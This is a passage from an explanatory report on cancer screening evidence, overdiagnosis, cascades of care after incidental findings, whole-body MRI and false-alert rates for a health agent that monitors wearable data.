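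The risk of overdiagnosis from prostate screening rises steeply with age. *Evaluating the Impact of Age on Prostate Cancer Overdiagnosis Using Long‐Term Follow‐Up* combined the CAP results with English death rates to estimate the chance that a man's screen-detected cancer would otherwise have stayed undiagnosed for at least 15 years. The chance was 16% at age 50, 32% at 70 and 58% at 80. Yet Adam Brentnall, the paper's lead author, writes in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to updated Cochrane review* (2026) that men over 70 have the highest rates of PSA testing in the UK. No programme invites them; they ask their doctors for the test, or their doctors offer it.

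Researchers have counted deaths far more carefully than the harms of screening. Cochrane's *Is a blood test (PSA) an effective screening method for prostate cancer?*, updated in May 2026, covers six studies with 789,086 men. It found no evidence in these studies on infections after biopsies, or on how often screening led to urinary, sexual or bowel problems, because such trials do not usually collect this information. The review reports little to no difference in quality of life, based on one study of 969 men, but Brentnall objects that the measure excluded men diagnosed with cancer.

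### How MRI and watchful waiting change the balance

In the older trials, a man with a raised PSA went straight to a biopsy, in which a doctor took 10 to 12 samples spread across the prostate without knowing where a tumour might be. Many clinics now do an MRI scan first and sample only what looks suspicious. Pathologists sort prostate cancers into five grade groups, and MRI often misses cancers in the first, least aggressive group, which helps to avoid overdiagnosis.

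Wallström, Jäderling and colleagues (2026) review the results in *Ongoing and completed clinical trials on prostate cancer screening using MRI*. In Sweden's Gothenburg 2 trial, the MRI pathway roughly halved diagnoses in the lowest grade group in the first round and cut them to a quarter in later rounds. It also found slightly fewer higher-grade cancers, though that difference could be due to chance. Of the 38 most aggressive or advanced cancers, only one was in a man whose scan had looked normal. In a second Swedish trial, STHLM3-MRI, 32% of men in the MRI group had a biopsy, compared with 73% in the group without MRI. No trial has yet shown that the MRI pathway prevents as many deaths as the old one.

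The second change is active surveillance, which spares many men immediate treatment. The UK National Screening Committee, which advises the British government, has combined both changes with the trial evidence to estimate what happens to 1,000 men aged 50 to 60 who are screened:

| Step or outcome | Men per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Positive PSA test | about 100 |
| Positive MRI, then biopsy | 34 |
| Prostate cancer diagnosis | 28 |
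| Likely overdiagnosed | up to 20 |
| Likely overtreated | 12 |
| Lives saved | up to 2 |

Five years after surgery, almost 20% of men leak urine and 50% have erection problems, though ageing accounts for some of this. If all twelve overtreated men chose surgery, about two would leak urine and six would have erection problems. The screening that led to these harms would also save up to two lives.

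The committee's figure of 20 in 28 overdiagnosed is much higher than the 16% that the CAP analysis gives for a man of 50. Much of the gap comes from how they define overdiagnosis. The CAP researchers asked whether a cancer would have been found without screening, while the committee asked whether it would have harmed the man. A harmless cancer that a doctor would have found ten years later therefore counts as overdiagnosis only under the committee's definition. That definition is closer to what matters to the patient but harder to measure, and the committee acknowledges that its figure rests partly on clinical judgement.

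The committee's treatment figures may be out of date. It assumes that 61% of men with the lowest-grade cancers will leave active surveillance for surgery or radiotherapy within 15 years, a rate taken from a trial that began recruiting around the turn of the century. Prostate Cancer Research (2026), a charity, argues that the economic model behind the committee's recommendation does not fully reflect current practice. Only about 8% of men with low-risk cancer in England and Wales received radical treatment in 2021, according to the CAP reanalysis. The two percentages don't measure the same thing, since men can start treatment years after diagnosis. But if later switching has also become rarer, the estimate of twelve overtreated men per thousand is too high.

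In March 2026 the UK National Screening Committee kept its position and recommended against screening all men (*Minutes published of UK NSC March 2026 meeting*, 2026). It supported a PSA test every two years only for men aged 45 to 61 who carry a harmful variant of the BRCA2 gene and have a family history of certain cancers. These men get prostate cancer more often, at a younger age and in a more aggressive form. Black men have a one in four lifetime risk of a diagnosis, compared with one in eight for white men, but the committee found the evidence too uncertain to recommend screening them. Screening may help Black men more than others if their cancers are more aggressive, but it would mostly produce more unnecessary treatment if their cancers are only more common.

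### Breast cancer

In 2012, the Independent UK Panel on Breast Cancer Screening, chaired by Michael Marmot, tried to settle a similar argument about mammography. From 11 randomised trials, it estimated that inviting women for screening reduces their risk of dying from breast cancer by about 20%. For every 10,000 women invited for 20 years from age 50, it estimated that screening would prevent 43 deaths and overdiagnose 129 women, or three women overdiagnosed for each death prevented.

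Both halves of that ratio are open to challenge. The panel took its overdiagnosis figure from only three trials, one in Malmö and two in Canada, because the other trials also screened the control group at the end. Ryser and colleagues' 2022 model doesn't depend on these old trials, and it estimates that about one in seven screen-detected cancers is overdiagnosed. That total includes about 6% of screen-detected cancers that would never have progressed and about 9% that would have progressed, but in women who would have died of something else first. By this estimate, more than half of overdiagnosis depends on the woman's remaining life expectancy, so stopping screening at a younger age would reduce it even with the same test.

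Researchers also disagree about how many deaths breast screening prevents. The Canadian trials enrolled nearly 90,000 women aged 40 to 59, and after 25 years 500 women in the mammography group and 505 in the control group had died of breast cancer. The Canadian researchers concluded that screening had not reduced deaths from breast cancer and that 22% of the cancers it detected were overdiagnosed. Radiologists have long objected that the mammograms were of poor quality and that staff may have steered women with lumps into the screening group. The Canadian result does not outweigh the pooled results of eleven trials, but nearly all of those eleven are decades old. Breast cancer treatment has improved since then, so finding a tumour early may now save fewer lives.

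### What AI added to mammography

The MASAI trial in Sweden is the best evidence so far on AI in a working screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. The software gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas, as Lund University explains. AI-supported screening reduced radiologists' reading work by 44% and found 29% more cancers than standard screening, according to ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

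Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that screening found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, most of them small and not yet in the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, the type most prone to overdiagnosis, but about half of these were high-grade, and there was no increase in the lowest grade. This mix is reassuring on the whole, because a system that only found more cancers unlikely to cause harm would have found more low-grade disease.

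The trial's main result came in January 2026 and concerned interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds because screening missed them or because they grew quickly. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial found that AI was not worse by more than the margin the researchers had set in advance. The Lancet's press release, which ecancer carried, presented the result as a 12% reduction, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers, 38 against 48, but the paper reports no significance test for this difference.

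Gommers and colleagues also found that AI raised sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5%, while specificity was 98.5% both with and without AI. Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers (those found at screening plus the interval cancers) that screening found, so detecting a harmless cancer raises it as much as detecting a deadly one. The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. If AI had prevented no interval cancers, the 76 extra detections would still have raised sensitivity to about 78%.

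Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, and about 11 fewer surfaced in the following two years. The other 65 or so would have turned up later, at the next mammogram or as a lump, or never. Two years of follow-up can't distinguish these possibilities, but later screening rounds could, by showing whether the control group catches up. Because both groups had mammograms, the trial can't measure overdiagnosis from mammography itself. It also did not measure deaths.

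MASAI also provides little evidence about an agent that starts from smartwatch data. The women were already attending a regularly scheduled programme, radiologists made the decisions, and the AI changed how they read images that the programme would have taken anyway.

### Bowel, cervix and lung

Bowel screening can prevent cancer as well as find it. Most bowel cancers grow from polyps, small lumps on the lining that a doctor using a camera can usually remove during the examination. The UK Flexible Sigmoidoscopy Screening Trial enrolled about 170,000 people aged 55 to 64 and offered a third of them a single examination of the lower bowel. After 17 years there were about seven fewer bowel cancers and nearly three fewer bowel cancer deaths per 1,000 people invited, and the protection was still evident at 21 years. Among the 40,000 or so people examined, the researchers recorded five perforated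 bowels, one from the examination and four from follow-up colonoscopies.

Most polyps would never have become cancer, so removing them is technically overtreatment on a large scale. Hardly anyone objects, because the person goes home the same day and doesn't become a cancer patient.

Colonoscopy examines the whole large bowel, but the trial evidence for it is weaker than its reputation suggests. In the NordICC trial of 84,585 people in Poland, Norway and Sweden, inviting people to have a colonoscopy led to about two fewer bowel cancers per 1,000 people after ten years, but the small difference in deaths could have been due to chance. Only 42% of those invited had the procedure, and ten years is early to judge a method that works by removing polyps.

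Cervical screening likewise finds abnormal cells before they turn into cancer. Most cervical cancer is caused by infection with human papillomavirus. In a trial of about 130,000 women in rural India, a single test for the virus cut deaths from the disease over eight years from about two per 1,000 women to one. These women had almost no other access to screening.

In Britain, estimates of the benefit of cervical screening differ more than tenfold. Raffle and colleagues (2003), in *Outcomes of screening to prevent cancer*, calculated from Bristol records that 1,000 women had to be screened for 35 years to prevent one death. During that time, more than 150 of them would have an abnormal smear result and more than 50 an abnormal biopsy. Peto and colleagues (2004), in *The cervical cancer epidemic that screening has prevented in the UK*, argued that cervical cancer would have become far more common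 in women born after 1950 without screening, and that screening would save about one in 80 of them. The size of the benefit depends on how many women would have died without screening, which nobody can observe. Cervical treatment is minor surgery, but women who have had it give birth prematurely more often.

Lung screening works differently, by selecting whom to test. The US National Lung Screening Trial enrolled 53,454 people aged 55 to 74 who had smoked the equivalent of at least a pack a day for 30 years and either still smoked or had quit within the past 15 years. Half had a CT scan once a year for three years, and half had chest X-rays. After about six and a half years, the CT group had 20% fewer lung cancer deaths, or about three fewer per 1,000 people. The Dutch-Belgian NELSON trial found 24% fewer lung cancer deaths among men after ten years.

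False alarms were very common. In the CT group, about 365 of every 1,000 people had at least one, and 25 of every 1,000 had an invasive procedure, such as a biopsy, as a result. In the X-ray group, 142 of every 1,000 had a false alarm. The trial's researchers at first estimated that about 18% of the lung cancers found by CT were overdiagnosed. After 11 years, nearly as many lung cancers had been diagnosed in the X-ray group as in the CT group, and the estimate fell to 3%.

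CT screening had a very different result in Taiwan, where hospitals promoted it to the general public and few women smoke. Gao, Wen, Wu and Welch (2022), in *Association of Computed Tomographic Screening Promotion With Lung Cancer Overdiagnosis Among Asian Women*, found that diagnoses of early-stage lung cancer in women rose sixfold between 2004 and 2018. Late-stage diagnoses stayed level, when they should have fallen if the additional early-stage cancers had been dangerous ones caught in time. If the 45-year-old runner with the wearable has never smoked, she is much more like these women than like the participants in the American trial. Having a parent with lung cancer raises her risk somewhat, but it remains far below a heavy smoker's.

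### Benefit and harm side by side

The figures below are per 1,000 people offered the test, except for lung and cervical screening, where they are per 1,000 people screened. The studies covered different periods, and scaling the figures to ten years would be misleading because harms tend to occur early, while the reduction in deaths tends to come late.

| Screening | Period | Deaths from the disease prevented | Harm counted |
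|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroblastoma, urine test (Germany) | early childhood | 0 | 0.07 overdiagnosed |
| Thyroid, ultrasound (South Korea) | one year, at the 2012 peak | none visible | about 0.6 extra diagnoses, most leading to surgery |
| Prostate, repeated PSA (ERSPC) | 23 years | 2.2 | 27 extra diagnoses |
| Prostate, one PSA invitation (CAP) | 15 years | 0.9 | 1.4 extra diagnoses |
| Breast, mammograms from age 50 (UK panel) | 20 years | 4.3 | 12.9 overdiagnosed |
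| Bowel, one sigmoidoscopy (UK trial) | 17 years | 2.6, and 7 fewer cancers | about 0.1 perforations |
| Lung, three CT scans of heavy smokers (US trial) | 6.5 years | 3 | 223 more people with false alarms, 2 more with major complications |
| Cervix, regular smears (UK) | 35 years or more | 1 to 12 | over 150 abnormal results, over 50 abnormal biopsies |

Successful screening programmes differ from the rest in how they affect people who don't benefit, not in how many deaths they prevent. Repeated PSA testing prevents nearly as many deaths as bowel screening, and mammography may prevent more than either. But having a bowel polyp removed takes an afternoon, while a man diagnosed with a harmless prostate cancer faces years of check-ups at best and incontinence at worst. In the European trial, there were a dozen extra diagnoses for each death prevented. If MRI and surveillance spare enough men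 from unnecessary treatment, saving two lives per thousand men may come to justify prostate screening, even without a better blood test.

Thyroid and neuroblastoma screening failed for a more basic reason that better aftercare would not fix. Deadly cases were either very rare or of a kind that the test could not catch early, while harmless ones were common. The ratio of dangerous to harmless cases can depend heavily on who is screened. In lung screening, dangerous disease is so common among heavy smokers that the benefits outweigh the harms, even with hundreds of false alarms per thousand people.

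The organised programmes also had limits on whom to test, how often and until what age, and somebody could stop them when the evidence no longer supported them, as Japan eventually did. Thyroid scanning in South Korea had no such limits, and PSA testing on request in Britain still has none. Both grew out of individual decisions that must each have seemed reasonable to the doctor and patient. An agent that suggests tests to one user at a time would work in much the same way, unless its developer sets limits across all users and counts what happens to them afterwards.

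## What happens after an unexpected finding?

An organised screening programme usually sets out in advance what follows an abnormal result, but when a test finds something nobody was looking for, the doctor and patient often have to decide the next step as they go.

Suppose the 45-year-old runner takes her assistant's advice and asks her doctor for a chest scan. The table shows one hypothetical but medically ordinary course of events.

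| What happens | How it could have stopped |
|---|---|
| Her doctor orders the CT scan. | The doctor explains that a slightly faster heartbeat is weak evidence of lung disease, and suggests waiting. |
| The scan shows a nodule, a small round spot, 9 millimetres wide. The radiologist can't tell a scar from an early cancer and recommends another scan in three months. | Someone finds an old scan with the same spot on it, unchanged for years. |
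| On the second scan, the nodule measures 10 millimetres. | The doctor points out that a millimetre is within the error of measurement, and they wait for a third scan. |
| A specialist takes a biopsy with a needle through the chest wall. Air leaks in around the lung, which partly collapses, and she spends two nights in hospital. | She compares the chance of cancer with the risk of the biopsy and chooses more scans instead. |
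| The biopsy shows no cancer, but the needle may have missed it, so she has scans for two more years. | The pathologist identifies a harmless cause, such as an old infection, and the doctor closes the case. |
| She sleeps badly before every scan and worries about every cough. | Her doctor tells her at the start how likely bad news is and when the scans will end. |

She never had cancer, and nobody made an obvious mistake. Ganguli (2022), in *Curbing Cascades of Care*, observes that each step in a cascade seems to follow rationally from the one before. Once she has been scanned, the specialist has to weigh a biopsy against leaving alone a spot that may be growing. Stopping at that point is also harder to justify than never scanning, because someone has to take responsibility for leaving a possible cancer in place.

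A real patient went through something similar at a veterans' clinic in Denver in 2012. According to MPR News' *When routine medical tests trigger a cascade of costly, unnecessary care* (2022), he came in with a painful hernia that needed surgery, but a doctor first ordered a routine chest X-ray, which seemed to show a mass in his lung. A CT scan found the lung clear but picked up something on an adrenal gland. The main harm was the delay to care he did need, because he had to have a second CT scan before the operation, which took place six months after he had come for help. Meredith Niess, the doctor who wrote up the case, considered the X-ray unnecessary from the start.

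### How common cascades are

Mold and Stein (1986) named the phenomenon in *The cascade effect in the clinical care of patients*. Once a cascade begins, its outcome can seem inevitable, and anxiety in the doctor or the patient helps keep it going.

For decades, most of the evidence on cascades came from single cases or particular tests. *Cascades of Care After Incidental Findings in a US National Survey* (Ganguli, Simpkin and colleagues, 2019) reports the experiences of 376 American internists (doctors who treat adults). Of these doctors, 94% had seen a cascade that led to nothing important, and 91% had seen one that found something doctors could act on, such as a cancer or a chronic disease. Cascades that led to nothing important were seen at least monthly by 31% of the doctors, compared with 15% for the useful kind.

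About 87% of the doctors said that cascades had harmed their patients. They mentioned psychological harm most often (68%), followed by the burden of treatment (65%) and financial cost (58%), while 16% reported physical harm. Many said cascades had also harmed them, through wasted time and effort (69%), frustration (53%) or anxiety (45%). Among the most recent cascades, 82% of those that found something important had harmed the patient or the doctor, almost as high a share as among those that found nothing important.

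These figures come from doctors' memories, and fewer than half of the eligible doctors replied, perhaps those with the strongest feelings about cascades. Most of the percentages are shares of doctors, not patients, so they don't give the chance that a particular patient will be harmed.

Insurance records provide a firmer measure. *Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades After Low-Value Preoperative Electrocardiogram* (Ganguli, Lupo and colleagues, 2019) studied 110,183 people without known heart disease who had cataract surgery under Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people. Good evidence shows that routine tests before this low-risk operation don't improve outcomes. Even so, 12,408 patients had an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Within 90 days, 16% of those who had an ECG had at least one further test, visit or treatment that could have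 resulted from it.

Much of that would have happened anyway, since older people often need heart tests. Patients who had an ECG had 5 to 11 more events per 100 people than those who didn't. The higher estimate includes eight extra tests per 100 people, but only one extra treatment per 300. Medicare paid about $3.3 million a year for the ECGs and up to $35 million for the care that followed.

The cascades could have cost less than $35 million, because the comparison between the two groups is imperfect. Medicare's total spending was $1,707 higher per patient in the ECG group, three times the extra spending on heart care. Those patients may have been sicker in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for, or their doctors may have been more inclined to order tests in general.

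Doctors often order routine tests for people who feel well. *Assessment of Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades After Routine Testing* (Ganguli, Lupo and colleagues, 2020) found that 19% of 75,275 older Americans had a routine ECG, urine test or thyroid test at their annual wellness visit.

### Why doctors keep going

Ganguli's survey also asked doctors why they had pursued their most recent incidental finding, and they could give more than one reason. Of the doctors, 59% thought the finding looked clinically important, 44% were following the norms of their practice or community, 31% worried about a lawsuit, and 20% said the patient had asked. MPR News reports that 41% of doctors in the same survey had continued a cascade even though they believed the next test was not medically important. Ganguli attributes this to a wish to avoid even the slightest risk of missing something deadly.

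Doctors have some reason to fear blame. Almost a fifth of the doctors had faced a malpractice suit, and 11% of those had been sued for failing to follow up an incidental finding. Doctors are much less likely to be sued for ordering an unnecessary scan.

The survey is less able to show how money influences testing, because few doctors would say they ordered a test for the fee. Only 16% thought that changing how insurers pay doctors would help, while two-thirds wanted laboratory and radiology reports to include evidence-based advice on what to do next. Yet most of American hospitals' income still depends on the number of services they provide. In the cataract study, cascades were more likely where there were more cardiologists and when a heart specialist performed the ECG. Specialists may see sicker patients, but the pattern is also consistent with supply creating some of its own demand.

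Experience with cascades does little to discourage doctors from ordering the tests that start them. About a third of doctors said that a cascade with an important discovery had made them more likely to order the same first test again, and about a third said that a fruitless one had made them less likely to. These effects roughly cancel out, even though fruitless cascades are more common.

### How often scans find something unexpected

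*Prevalence and outcomes of incidental imaging findings* (O’Sullivan, Muntinga and colleagues, 2018) provides the most complete figures, combining 20 systematic reviews that covered 627,073 patients. Some patients had no symptoms, and others had symptoms unrelated to the finding. An incidental finding appeared in 45% of people who had a chest CT, 38% of those who had a CT scan of the colon and 34% of those who had a heart MRI. The rate was 22% for MRI scans of the brain or spine and lowest, at 2%, for whole-body PET scans.

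How often a finding proved malignant depended heavily on the organ.

| Organ with the incidental finding | Share malignant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Breast | 42% | 31–54% |
| Ovary | 28% | 11–48% |
| Thyroid | 28% | 20–37% |
| Colon | 17% | 12–21% |
| Prostate | 11% | 1–28% |
| Parotid (a salivary gland) | 5% | 2–10% |
| Brain, adrenal gland | close to 0% | below 1% |

Results varied so much across the underlying studies that only the adrenal estimate met the researchers' standards for both consistency and amount of evidence. The finding that led to the Denver patient's second CT scan was therefore one of the few that doctors could have dismissed with some confidence.

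A high malignancy rate in the table is not always a good reason to investigate. More than a quarter of the thyroid findings were malignant, but doctors in South Korea diagnosed tens of thousands of such cancers with no visible fall in deaths. To decide whether to pursue a finding, a doctor needs to know how likely it is to cause harm if left alone, and the review couldn't provide this.

The most relevant result for someone like the runner comes from a review of chest CT, in which 917 incidental findings needed further investigation and 19 were definitely malignant. That is about 48 findings to investigate for each confirmed cancer.

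### Whole-body MRI in healthy people

Several companies sell MRI scans of most of the body to people who feel well. MRI uses no X-rays, so most of the risk comes from what happens after the scan. The market leader, Prenuvo, charges $2,499, and its competitor Ezra charges from $899 for a partial scan to $3,999 for its fullest one, according to *Researchers Say Whole-Body MRI Companies Are Inflating the Scans’ Medical Benefits* (MedCity News, 2026). Insurance doesn't cover these scans. Both sides in the debate put the number of customers at over 100,000. That figure must be out of date, because *Radiologists speak out against whole-body MRI screening in prominent editorial* (Radiology Business) notes that Prenuvo alone reported reaching it in 2024.

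Between 4% and 90% of people without symptoms have a finding on MRI, depending on what researchers count. Gibson, Paul and colleagues (2018), in *Potentially serious incidental findings on brain and body magnetic resonance imaging*, counted only findings likely to threaten a person's lifespan, quality of life or major body functions. *The impact of reporting magnetic resonance imaging incidental findings* cites a pooled figure for such findings and a higher one from UK Biobank, a large British health study. The German figure below comes from *Letter to the Editor* by Patel, Brook and Durand (2026), three Prenuvo employees who defend the scans. The Radiological Society of North America's *Whole-Body MRI Expands, Leaving Patients Weighing Risks* describes the first 18 months of a scanning service at Weill Cornell, a medical college in New York.

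| People scanned | Kind of finding | Share of people |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly 28,000 adults in pooled studies | Potentially serious | 3.9% |
| The same adults | Potentially serious or uncertain | 12.8% |
| 1,000 UK Biobank participants | Potentially serious | about 18% |
| 2,500 German adults | Potentially relevant | 36% |
| About 160 Weill Cornell patients | Needing follow-up, but not worrisome in itself | about 30% |
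| The same patients | Any | 90% |

Few of these findings are cancer. *The rise of commodity care* (Neczypor, 2025) puts the tumour detection rate below 2%. If 30% of people need follow-up, at least fifteen people have follow-up for each tumour found, and some of those tumours would never have caused trouble.

In 2023 the American College of Radiology said there was not enough evidence to recommend the scans for people without symptoms. The Netherlands doesn't allow them for screening healthy people, according to Thomas Kwee, a Dutch radiologist quoted by RSNA. In a May 2026 opinion piece in the medical journal JAMA, two American radiologists, Matthew Davenport and Scott Reeder, warned the public against buying the scans. They cited the 100,000 customers but did not track what happened to them.

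According to the doctors in Page's *Doctors urge caution regarding elective MRI scans*, about three in ten scans show something uncertain. Overdiagnosis is one of their worries, and they add that aggressive cancers grow too fast for an MRI to help. Page also quotes Davenport on a trial of ovarian cancer screening, in which doctors found 212 cancers in the screened group and operated unnecessarily on more than 1,000 women, without reducing deaths. Reeder told MedCity News that an MRI could lead to similar harm if a doctor orders a biopsy of an ambiguous spot on a kidney. The patient might bleed and end up in hospital, or have the kidney removed because of a cancer that would never have shortened their life.

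Patel and colleagues object that this reasoning relies on failed tests for single organs. Whole-body MRI also finds fatty liver, fibroids and aneurysms (bulges in an artery that can burst), which are common or dangerous and often go undiagnosed. They argue that a high follow-up rate reflects the number of organs examined rather than an excess of false positives. They also point out that evidence of harm from these scans is limited.

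The sellers are right that a scan for twenty conditions will flag more people than a scan for one, even if every flag is accurate. But an accurate finding helps only if acting on it leaves the person better off. For fatty liver, the main advice is to lose weight and drink less, which a doctor can give without a $2,499 scan. The sellers have a stronger case with aneurysms, since an operation can prevent a fatal bleed, but many aneurysms never burst and the operation itself can kill.

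Other companies say their methods avoid the worst problems. Function Health, which owns Ezra, told MedCity News that it focuses on the highest-risk cancers in selected organs and grades the risk of what it finds. SimonMed uses AI at every stage and has specialist radiologists read each part of the body. Either approach could reduce false positives, but doctors still wouldn't know which of the real cancers are harmless.

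Only a large randomised trial could show whether the scans save lives. Otis Brawley, a cancer specialist at Johns Hopkins University, estimates that it would need 50,000 to 150,000 people and take 10 to 30 years. Davenport doubts that the companies want one, because a failure would destroy the product, while a success would bring prices down and oblige insurers to cover the scans. None of Prenuvo's 50 published papers is a randomised trial that measured deaths. Its chief medical officer, Dan Durand, asks whether mammography would exist today if critics had written about it this way in the 1980s. But by then researchers were already testing it in randomised trials, including the one in Malmö.

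In December 2026, Prenuvo presented a follow-up study in which it asked a subset of its patients, about 14 months after their scans, how they felt. According to the headline of Imaging Technology News' *Research* (2026), participants thought the benefits outweighed the worry. Their answers are useful because critics often assume that the scans cause lasting anxiety. But these people had chosen to be scanned, and anyone with an overdiagnosed cancer would probably be among the most grateful.

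Customers may also have heard only about the benefits beforehand. *Magnetic lure of MRI scans* (Schwitzer, 2026) describes an analysis of 11 Australian websites promoting the scans. The sites contained 188 statements about possible benefits and 14 about possible harms, and five of them mentioned no harms.

Nobody has shown that whole-body MRI does more harm than good in healthy people. Ateev Mehrotra, a physician and researcher at Brown University, thinks it probably does, but he calls this a guess and wants publicly funded research. The balance may be different for people at high risk, such as patients with a genetic syndrome that causes cancer (Davenport, 2026, *Why More Medical Testing Doesn’t Always Make Us Healthier*). An adult who understands the uncertainty can reasonably decide to buy a scan, but that is a poor reason for an agent to suggest one to somebody who had never thought of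 it.

### Costs to other patients

Private scanning companies can add to the supply of scanners, but patients usually get follow-up care in ordinary clinics. Neczypor notes that the companies explain the results to patients and then leave them to find further care themselves. Manjiri Dighe, a radiologist in Seattle quoted by RSNA, says that these patients may take MRI appointments from people who urgently need them for cancer treatment, and that insurers pay for the follow-up.

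*Cancer Diagnostic Delay Rates Associated With a Population-Based Screening Trial* (Mann, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such delays can happen. It examines whether NHS-Galleri, a large trial of a blood test for many cancers, affected waiting times in the eight of England's 21 cancer regions that took part. The researchers measured the share of patients with suspected cancer who got an answer within 28 days of referral, and compared how it changed in those eight regions with how it changed in the other 13.

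Ranji explains in *AI might get you a quicker diagnosis* that delays became more likely during the first year in the regions with the trial, even after adjustment for staffing and hospital beds. People with a positive blood test needed the same CT scans, specialists and biopsies as people whose doctors had referred them because of symptoms.

The explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't prove it. The trial enrolled only about 140,000 people and tested the blood of half of them, so the patients it flagged must have been a small fraction of those waiting. Something else about the eight regions may have contributed to the delays. Ranji nevertheless expects that AI could have the same effect if it leads doctors and patients to order more tests, because speeding up one person's diagnosis could make everyone else wait longer.

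### What an agent could change

An agent with access to a person's records could stop a cascade at several points. It could find the old scan that shows the runner's nodule hasn't changed, which a busy doctor at a different hospital might never see. It could explain how often such a nodule is cancer. Two-thirds of the surveyed doctors wanted this kind of advice in reports. It could also warn her before the first scan that an unexpected finding is likely.

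Since 2021, American patients have had a legal right to see their test results electronically as soon as they are available, often before a doctor has explained them. Siobhan Kierans, a radiologist at Weill Cornell, worries about patients who read an unclear finding at 11 p.m. and rush to the emergency room. Her hospital uses a language model to write its MRI reports in plain words, but also requires a phone call with each patient to discuss the results. An agent could calm these patients right away, provided its explanation is correct.

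Advising against follow-up is harder. Mulligan, Ganguli and Rudin (2022), in *Promoting Patient Clinician Conversations to Reduce Cascades of Care*, set out to design a way for patients and doctors to discuss whether to continue, and an agent could help a patient prepare for that conversation. But doctors often ignore software that recommends doing less. Electronic warnings about unnecessary tests led doctors to cancel only 10% to 13% of those tests, according to one maker's internal analysis reported by MPR News. A patient who brings an agent's argument for waiting may be more persuasive, because a doctor worried about a lawsuit has less to fear if the patient has asked to wait. Or the doctor may trust the software even less when it comes from the patient's phone.

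Fear of being blamed and sued pushes doctors towards more follow-up, and the agent's developer would share that fear. A user could sue the developer if the agent advises against a biopsy and the nodule turns out to be cancer, but may be grateful for a biopsy that wasn't needed. A cautious legal department would therefore tend to push the agent towards more follow-up too.

An agent could also make cascades worse by making follow-up easier. Some cascades end because the patient never calls the clinic, can't get a morning off work or forgets about the letter. An agent could remove those obstacles by booking the scan, arranging the time off and sending reminders until the patient goes. It could also search years of old reports and bring up forgotten findings.

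Some of those forgotten findings are dangerous. In Ganguli's survey, 59% of doctors had seen a cascade uncover a cancer, and a person who misses a follow-up scan for lack of time or money may be the one who needed it. Inconvenience is a bad way to decide who gets tested because it is unrelated to who is ill. But it limits the number of tests, and an agent that removes it without applying a medical reason to stop testing would let that number rise.

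The effect could be large even if the agent rarely suggests a scan. Suppose it has ten million users and persuades one in a hundred to have a chest CT. At the rate in O'Sullivan's review, about 45,000 of those 100,000 people would have unexpected findings. If 28% of the findings needed further investigation, as in the chest CT review, about 12,600 people would join the same queues as patients with symptoms such as a six-week cough.

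## What changes when monitoring never stops?

Screening programmes test people at most once a year. An agent connected to a watch can test the same person every day, and each test is another chance for a wrong result.

Suppose an agent follows 20 signals, such as resting heart rate and skin temperature, and checks each one monthly for signs of disease. Each check has a specificity of 99%, slightly better than the 98.5% that radiologists achieved in the MASAI mammography trial. Over a year the agent makes 240 checks and raises an average of 2.4 false alerts per healthy user. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alert is

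$$1 - 0.99^{240} \approx 91\%$$

To hold the chance of at least one false flag in 240 checks to 5%, each check needs a specificity *s* such that $s^{240} = 0.95$. That is about 99.98%, or one false flag in roughly 4,700 checks.

| Signals and frequency | Checks a year | Expected false alerts a year | Chance of at least one | Specificity per check that holds the chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
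| 1 signal, yearly | 1 | 0.01 | 1% | 95% |
| 1 signal, monthly | 12 | 0.12 | 11% | 99.6% |
| 20 signals, monthly | 240 | 2.4 | 91% | 99.98% |
| 20 signals, daily | 7,300 | 73 | nearly 100% | 99.9993% |

More checks produce more false alerts, but the number of sick people stays the same. If 100 of 10,000 users have a disease, monthly checks of 20 signals would send false alerts to about 9,000 healthy people in a year and correct alerts to at most 100 sick people.

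A Japanese study came close to this in practice, using a home blood pressure monitor that also records a 30-second ECG to look for atrial fibrillation (AF), an irregular heartbeat. In *Rates and predictors of hospital visits after "Possible AF" alerts*, Kakei, Senoo and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,820 people aged 60 or over with high blood pressure. The researchers asked them to take two recordings every morning and two every evening for three months, about 360 in all. The monitor reported "possible AF" at least once to 1,700 people, and cardiologists who read the recordings confirmed it in 220. The other 1,480 were 41% of the participants without confirmed AF. If errors were random, a specificity of about 99.85% per recording would be enough to give that many people at least one false alert.

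### Ways to reduce false alerts

The 91% figure assumes that errors in different signals are independent, but they aren't. A cold can raise heart rate, breathing rate and skin temperature on the same night, causing several false flags at once. The average stays at 2.4 flags a year, but an agent that combines simultaneous flags into one message will disturb the user less often. If all 20 signals always moved together, the yearly chance of a false alert would fall to 11%, the same as for a single signal. But the signals would also miss the same cases of disease, so tracking all 20 would detect no more of them than tracking one.

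False alarms also recur in the same people. Someone with frequent harmless extra heartbeats may set off a rhythm alarm every month, while most users never do. A doctor could examine that person once and switch the alarm off, but then it would not alert them if they later developed atrial fibrillation.

A confirmation rule makes the agent wait for a second positive result before it sends an alert. If two checks at 99% specificity err independently, both are wrong once in 10,000 times, and the yearly chance of a false alert falls from 91% to about 2%. If the second check repeats the first one's mistake 30% of the time, the yearly chance is still 51%. A different kind of test, such as an ECG after a flag from a light sensor, is therefore more useful than repeating the same test.

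Requiring a second positive check to confirm the first lowers sensitivity. If each check catches 90% of cases and the misses are independent, both checks will catch only 81%. The agent can check for a lasting disease again next month, so a miss mostly delays detection. But a disease that comes and goes may have stopped by the second check, and the agent may never report it.

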